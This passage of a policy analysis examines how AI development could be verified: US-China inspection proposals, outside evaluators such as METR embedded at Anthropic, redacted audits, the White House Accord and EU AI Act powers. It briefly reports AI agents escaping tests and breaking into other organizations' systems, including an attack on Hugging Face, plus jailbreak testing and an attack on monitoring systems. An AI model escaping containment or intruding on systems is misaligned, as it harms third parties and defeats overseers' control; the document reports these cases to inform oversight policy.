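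Amodei's plan is more ambitious. Its first step is to put independent evaluators inside each frontier company, its second is to have companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another, and its third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. According to The New Indian Express, he sets out four ascending levels of coordination with China. The first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and the fourth is a full pause.

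The required access does not rise steadily from one level to the next. Two governments could promise not to use AI to make biological weapons and admit no inspectors, since the Biological Weapons Convention has none either. Checking that promise properly would be extremely intrusive, because inspectors would have to know what government laboratories were asking their models. A speed limit would require access to training records and perhaps to day-to-day research. Amodei concedes that companies might be able to game limits on inputs such as compute. For example, if a treaty limited growth in each developer's training compute to 50% a year, a developer that also doubled the efficiency of its methods would still triple its effective compute in a year.

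A government would have to give up far more under a full pause than under a speed limit, but a pause could be easier to check. Inspectors would only have to establish that no large training run was under way, rather than measure how quickly AI systems were improving. It would still be difficult to tell training from ordinary use of the same chips.

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need a body like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. It would oversee projects above some threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Its inspections would go deeper than most of the IAEA's work, since a model's abilities are harder to examine than a stock of uranium. The United States and China would also have to accept inspection on the same terms as everyone else,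 which they have never done under nuclear safeguards.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would allow the deepest access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's AI. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the upper limit.

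Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in 18 days but take about five years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster could not do much forbidden training. A rule this strict would cover many universities and ordinary companies as well as the leading developers.

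At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, which Scher and colleagues think is probably necessary to check reliably how people use them. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips will later reduce the number of inspections. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips using supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban may be the most intrusive part, because an idea for a better algorithm doesn't require a facility and could exist only in a few people's notes.

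The draft gives military and intelligence data centers special treatment. A treaty this strict almost has to, because no modern armed force that relies on AI could operate with fewer than 16 chips. Leniency toward those sites would make the treaty easier to sign but also leave more room for a secret training run.

| Proposal | What it would limit | What the other country's inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
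| AI Dialogue and incident channel (agreed) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shih and colleagues | No single limit, only claims that someone can check | Depends on the approach |
| Amodei, first level | AI-assisted biological weapons | Nothing, if the ban relies on trust |
| Amodei, third level | The speed at which AI improves AI | Training records and probably research |
| OpenAI's version of the IAEA | Projects above a threshold | Systems, audits and test results |
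| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Chips continuously, and suspected sites on demand |

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, could expose sensitive information and has too little political support today. They accept these drawbacks because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to threaten human extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. A government that thought the risk much smaller would have little reason to accept inspectors on these terms.

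Their treaty would also depend on countries that had no part in designing it. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, which could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to draw or pressure nearly every other country into joining. Aditya Sinha makes a contrary point about Amodei's plan in The New Indian Express, arguing that every measure intended to slow China also slows countries further behind, such as India.

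### The leader and the laggard

A limit that froze both countries at their current level would leave the United States ahead. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If the United States expects to win, it has less reason to stop or to let inspectors learn how it got ahead.

Sinha describes a model of this race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between two countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. There are four possible outcomes. Both countries may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the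 time to sprint. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful. Cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

A simpler example with arbitrary numbers shows why widening the lead may not produce a deal. Suppose winning is worth 100 and the race has a 15% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves no winner. If it doesn't, the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.85 × 0.8 × 100, or 68, to the leader and 17 to the laggard. If a verified freeze were worth 70 to the leader and 10 to the laggard, the leader would sign but the laggard would refuse.

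Now suppose chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%. Racing becomes worth 76.5 to the leader and 8.5 to the laggard. The laggard would now accept the freeze, but the leader would refuse. Changing the terms would not help in either case, because racing is worth 85 to the two countries together and the freeze only 80.

If both governments instead come to see a catastrophe as a loss of 60, rather than just as nobody winning the prize, racing is worth 9 less to each. With the original 80% chance, racing is worth 59 to the leader and 8 to the laggard, so both would sign.

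Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual deal. In the first case above, a believable threat to leave the laggard worse off by 8 would be enough to make it sign, provided that making the threat left the leader almost no worse off. But the deal would then need inspectors, and Iraq's example suggests that a government that admits inspectors under pressure may do little to help them. China also has far more ways to retaliate than Iraq had.

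Both countries would have something to hide from inspectors. American companies would worry most about revealing their training methods. China, like Britain in the 1930s, might not want inspectors to discover how far behind it was.

The size of the American lead is disputed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. WYSO reports that, by some measures, Chinese models are already as capable as American ones. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips. These judgments are compatible, since the first two concern models and the third concerns chips, but they could make both governments overconfident. If American officials expect a lasting lead because of chips, and Chinese officials expect to catch up because of their models, both would see a freeze as a bad deal.

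The hypothetical agreement in War on the Rocks, under which both countries would declare their large training runs, has a better chance because it would not freeze anything. It would still work only if neither country expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if each stood to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up with a rival's surprise than it gained from secrecy. American leaders do not talk as if the first condition holds. Sinha quotes Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Bessent saying that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Politicians exaggerate, but if they believe even part of this, they have little reason to tell China what the United States is training.

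### Which conditions for acceptance are present

In the earlier cases, inspections lasted when governments shared an interest in a particular limit. The leaders of the United States and China have both expressed concern in some form about losing control of AI, but the two countries have not agreed on any limit that inspectors could check. A serious accident might change that quickly. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents persuaded Amodei that the industry had to slow down, but Trump continued to reject a slowdown.

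The official September statements refer to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Trump and Xi have been careful to return each other's courtesies, including greeting each other at the airport. Equal inspection rights would still produce unequal results, because the United States has much more computing capacity to inspect. To account for this, an agreement could have inspectors check an equal share of each country's chips instead of an equal number of sites, but nobody has found an equally simple way to balance what each side would learn about the other's models.

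Trump and Xi have better personal relations than American and Soviet leaders had for much of the Cold War. But neither has offered to expose military secrets to inspectors, as Gorbachev did. Trump has also become less able to deliver a deal since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to an analyst quoted by CNA.

AI is also part of the trade dispute, so an inspection agreement would be hard to protect from other quarrels. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Analysts told CNA that China was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If China had agreed by then to admit American inspectors to its data centers, suspending their visits would be an obvious way to retaliate, as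 Russia showed under New START.

Inspectors would also need a counterpart in the other government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese ministries, security agencies and other bodies with an interest in AI, but finds none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American negotiators could therefore reach an understanding with one ministry while a different one controlled the data center.

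The Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years to produce several overlapping arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty. One would be a channel for technical bodies in the two countries to discuss how they evaluate models. Both governments could probably accept this now, because each would test its own country's models and choose which results to share. If both sides then ran the same test on the same openly released model, they could compare results without revealing secrets. Each would learn whether the other's evaluators were competent and honest before deciding whether to give them access.

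## What AI companies have agreed to let outsiders see

Some American AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, though only ones they choose. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, had office space at the company and access to its internal systems. Anthropic agreed to this publicly and on stated terms, but it chose the evaluator and could later withdraw its consent, which affects how far outsiders can rely on METR's reports.

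### What a company risks and gains

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Safeguards under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would have drawbacks for the evaluation, since staff may speak less candidly when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator that can work at only one company at a time depends heavily on staying there.

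Keeping evaluators away from secrets is not a good solution either, because the same fact can matter to both a rival and an evaluator. For example, a rival would want to steal a training method that doubles the pace of progress, and an evaluator would want to know about it because dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than expected.

Access can also delay a product. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that calls for early government access to frontier models, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for this access before a release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days and that the industry objected. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not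 release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei estimates that the company probably lost a large part of its several-month lead by waiting.

Evaluators may also find something embarrassing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document by the company, notes that Anthropic itself disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. A company with outside evaluators has less control over when such news comes out, and a written finding could help someone suing the company show that it knew about a danger.

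In return, the company gains credibility with customers, investors and governments that have no reason to take its word. It may also gain assurance about its rivals. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, because a company that slows down will want to know whether its competitors have too. It gets that assurance only if its competitors also admit evaluators, so the first company to admit them bears the burden before it sees this benefit.

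A company might also hope that voluntary access will make a stricter law seem unnecessary. Anthropic's conduct only partly fits this motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that includes auditing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic would find such a law easier to comply with than its competitors would, since it already has evaluators in its offices, but it would no longer be free to remove them.

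### From testing models to reviewing risk reports

Companies began by voluntarily giving outsiders access to their models. In 2023 leading developers promised the Biden administration that they would test the safety and security of their systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test models before and after release. In November 2024 the institute published its first evaluation, in which it and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that the model's safeguards should have blocked.

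Such tests miss a developer's internal practices. Outsiders got closer to these when Anthropic began publishing risk reports, in which it argues that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined one of the first, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions. METR thought the exercise was close to the kind of scrutiny it wanted, but that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

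Later reviews were more critical, and at least one led to changes. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and a revision it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. In May, METR judged that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The company had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and said that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it.

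Evaluators had meanwhile begun to look at models that the public could not use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, according to METR's publications list.

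### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

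In negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve whole reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

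Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 in a post called "An update on independent evaluators". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
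| Third | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the first tier and was reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

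Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff could share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic could not veto publication, but it could require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it did not reveal the redacted content.

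Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who worked with Anthropic on other projects could not see the embedded team's work. Anthropic withheld its architecture partly because evaluators might also work for competitors, but said it would try to share details when a question required them. These terms resemble managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

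Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and the bank does not choose them. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision* describes how Federal Reserve examiners issue formal criticisms, which stay open until the bank has fixed the problem. METR has no such power and can only publish its findings, though this has some value because bank examiners' findings are generally confidential. Bank supervision also changes. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and to rely more on a bank's internal auditors if those auditors were rated satisfactory.

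The number of evaluators is another difference. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and would treat their findings as pilot results. Suppose Anthropic made 200 important safety decisions in a year and three were seriously wrong. A team that examined 20 decisions at random would miss all three about 73% of the time, and one that examined 100 would miss all three about 12% of the time. Evaluators can do better than chance if staff tell them where to look, which is a good reason to let them interview staff privately.

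### METR's reviews of October and November 2026

On October 20 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In August Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

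Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public text could have agreed with Anthropic's rating but trusted its monitoring too much. That mistake would matter for later models, because a rating that depends on weak capabilities stops being valid as capabilities grow.

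The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, was published on November 5 and covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, within an agreed scope that excluded especially sensitive topics. Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR in a small number of cases.

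METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The clearest public evidence METR had was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it.

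Some of the other evidence was subjective. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR found such answers hard to interpret. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an evaluator that left earlier might have reached a different conclusion.

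Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from this review, a broader right than it kept under the October terms for embedded evaluators. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that readers could not assess much of the evidence themselves and had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal, partly because the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

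ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what caused the speed-up could help other developers go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but a company could give the second for almost anything it wanted to hide about its methods.

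METR also compared the August risk report with a private version and other nonpublic data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the new findings showed that the company had already crossed it. In a securities filing on November 10, five days after the review, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may not have caused the change, because McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood.

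### Reading a redacted audit

A company can withhold material from the evaluator or only from the public, with different effects. Suppose a reader thinks a risk is equally likely to be high or low. An evaluator who sees everything says "low" in 90% of cases where the risk is low and 10% of cases where it is high. If that evaluator says "low", the reader should be 90% confident that the risk is low. Another evaluator, who sees less, also says "low" in 90% of low-risk cases, but does so in 30% of high-risk cases. If this evaluator says "low", the reader should be only 75% confident.

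Redactions made after an evaluator has finished don't make its verdict less accurate, but they make it harder for readers to tell what kind of evaluator produced it. METR's right to describe its access and say what its conclusions depended on is therefore valuable even when it can't print the evidence. These disclosures also let readers ignore redactions that don't matter. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of the redactions in an earlier report on OpenAI had affected the report's conclusions or tone.

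Readers have more reason to believe an evaluator when it contradicts the company that gave it access, as METR did about the August report. It is less clear whether the finding that Anthropic was accelerating went against the company's interests. The finding was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but it could also have appealed to investors, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

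In both autumn reviews, Anthropic's public account looked too reassuring once the evaluator had seen private material. That is a reason to discount similar statements when no outsider has seen the evidence behind them. The two reviews are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because the same evaluator did both, at the same company, and companies that let no outsiders in may have more to hide.

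Narrower redaction rules will be of limited help. Anthropic must now fit each redaction into a predefined category, but it considers details of training and compute commercially sensitive, and METR most needed those details to explain the acceleration. A second evaluator could also be allowed to read the unredacted report and say whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Readers would still have to rely on others' judgment, but no longer on a single organization's.

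### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a less demanding promise to the US government on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord contained four commitments and no dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The White House published dates on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies.

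By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Stan's report uses the phrase "monitor model safety" for the work of both the auditors and the companies' own teams, so it is unclear what the auditors are supposed to add. The auditors do not have to finish their work by any date, and the published deadlines do not specify which models they should examine, what standard they should apply, how much they may see, or whether they may publish. A company could apparently meet the deadline by signing a contract for a short review of its written policies. This may require very little of Anthropic, which already has evaluators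 in its offices, but could require more of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips and is less used to outsiders testing its models.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, has proposed standards that would fill some of these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors at the first level examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at the fourth continuously verify a company's claims, using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. If an audit report stated its level, readers would know how much confidence the report could support, which they can't learn from an announcement that a company "has an auditor".

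METR's arrangement at Anthropic has the continuity of the higher levels but not their resistance to deception. The six people involved rely on colleagues' candor and cannot see the architecture, so they would struggle to detect a company's deliberate attempt to mislead them. The accord sets deadlines without specifying a level. If the government adopted even the lowest level as a minimum, two companies that both claimed to have met the December deadline could be compared.

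### When the company chooses its examiner

A company's consent gives an evaluator access, but it doesn't establish that other people should believe the findings, because those whom a dangerous model might harm had no say in choosing the evaluator.

A company's choice of evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a risk's true level is 50 on a scale of 100, and honest evaluators' estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. If a company can tell in advance which of three independent evaluators will give the lowest estimate, and hires that one, the result will average about 42. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, also warn that private evaluators with financial interests can produce biased results even when they act in good faith.

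METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use, and METR says it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that lost this access would have much less to study, so companies can put pressure on it even if they don't pay it.

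METR's record so far does not suggest that it has given in to such pressure. In May 2026 it said that the evidence in an Anthropic report did not support the report's conclusion. By the autumn it had much deeper access, so Anthropic evidently did not punish the criticism. This is limited reassurance, though, because it involves only one company and one respected critic, and the company is trying to show that outside evaluation works.

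The arrangement with SecureBio creates a more worrying incentive. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after SecureBio finished its review. Anthropic may only want to see whether the group is competent and can keep secrets. But an evaluator that knows the company will read its report before deciding whether to expand its access and rights may soften a criticism without being asked.

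Companies can also change their promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the full definition it had promised. Anthropic answered that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic committed in its 2026 policy to work toward comprehensive external review, but, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it can change that policy at any time.

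### Making evaluators more independent

Pooled funding would weaken the link between an evaluator's verdict and its fee. Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the compute they use for training, and an independent board could assign evaluators to them. This would matter most for commercial evaluators such as Faculty, which might hope for more business from the companies they examine. It would do little for METR unless the board could also assign access, which is what METR needs from the companies.

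With accreditation, an outside body would decide who is competent and independent enough to evaluate a frontier developer. Anthropic currently asks for expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, and it rules out evaluators that own a stake in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic both sets them and judges whether an evaluator meets them. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) leaves accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability as open questions on which its authors should have no privileged voice, because they have a declared interest in the outcome. Evaluators are also scarce, and strict rules against having worked with AI companies could exclude most of the people who know how to do the job.

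Publication rights have advanced the furthest, since evaluators in Anthropic's upper two tiers can publish without the company's approval. The day before Anthropic announced those tiers, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Promptness matters because a company that cannot veto a report may still be able to argue over redactions until the model is out of date. Publishing a problem makes it harder for the company to ignore, but does not force the company to fix it.

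Fixed terms would protect an evaluator from dismissal after an unwelcome finding. A contract might run for two years and let the company end it early only for a stated reason, such as a proven leak. If the contract also set out at the start when SecureBio's access would increase, it would resolve the problem with SecureBio's incentive. Over a long term, however, evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to adopt their views. Rotating individuals while keeping the same organization would reduce that risk but would require more time to train newcomers.

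Car safety offers some evidence that voluntary testing can work when the tester is independent. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published standardized crash ratings since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because they want good ratings. AI companies might have a similar motive if customers could compare them on a common scale. But a crash tester needs only a finished car, which it can buy from a dealer. An evaluator who wants to see an unreleased model, how it was trained or the company's incident records needs the company's permission unless a law grants access.

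## When the law can compel access

Legislators can give outsiders access that a company would refuse. They can let officials demand documents, require the company to undergo a third-party audit, or let officials inspect the model or the premises directly. Direct inspection can reveal the most, provided the government has people who know how to do it.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind the main chatbots. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers have had to comply since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, could only engage with them informally for the first year. It gained the power to compel developers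 on August 2, 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

*Article 91* gives the European Commission the mildest power, which is to demand the technical documentation that developers must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the developer must answer.

The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, or the Commission to appoint independent experts to do it. The office may do this if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

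The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can match or exceed the access of the developer's own employees. METR, by comparison, cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about copyright would probably not justify a demand for the weights.

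The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This keeps the developer from learning the tests and preparing later models to pass them. But it prevents the developer from checking what the evaluators looked at or copied. Vaynman thinks that kind of control makes hosts willing to accept monitoring. The EU relies on legal duties instead. Experts must keep secrets and maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss those who fail to protect confidential information.

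The Commission selects the experts through an open call or from its scientific panel, and considers whether they have shared owners, staff or resources with a developer or had a contract with one in the past 12 months. The developer can object but has no veto. This selection process makes the experts more independent than evaluators whom a company invites. It may also exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, since many have worked under contract to developers.

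If a case could lead to a fine, the accused company has a right to see the evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, including documents from other companies, though the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. These advisers cannot be employees of the company and must not pass on what they read. A developer that answers the Commission's questions therefore has to consider that a competitor's advisers might read the answers.

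Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a company can be fined just for refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million. It might be willing to pay that to keep its training methods secret, but the European Commission can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

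Amendments in 2026 added a power to enter buildings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary.

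This power covers AI systems, not models as such. The difference may be small for the largest developers, because the power does cover a chatbot if the same company built both it and the underlying model. Geography is a bigger limit, because officials can enter only premises inside the EU. They could search a developer's Dublin office but not the data center at New Carlisle. Access to the model itself is not limited in this way, because a developer in California can give an evaluator in Brussels remote access.

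### How far Brussels has gone

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks as the AI Office's first choice and formal powers as a fallback. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so.

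Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release, and another to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

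The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such exception for models.

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). A demand for documents cannot uncover an incident that the company never noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that companies did not always know what their agents were doing and that Brussels had learned of some cases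 from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

| Power | What it reaches | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Documents and written answers | More than 30 requests |
| Model evaluation | The model, possibly including weights and code | None announced |
| On-site inspection | Premises in the EU, for AI systems | None announced |
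| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None announced |

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson said on the record only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

A case would have to settle whether the act covers a model still in testing. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including one of the act's lead negotiators, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman replies that the act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggest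 another route, treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly.

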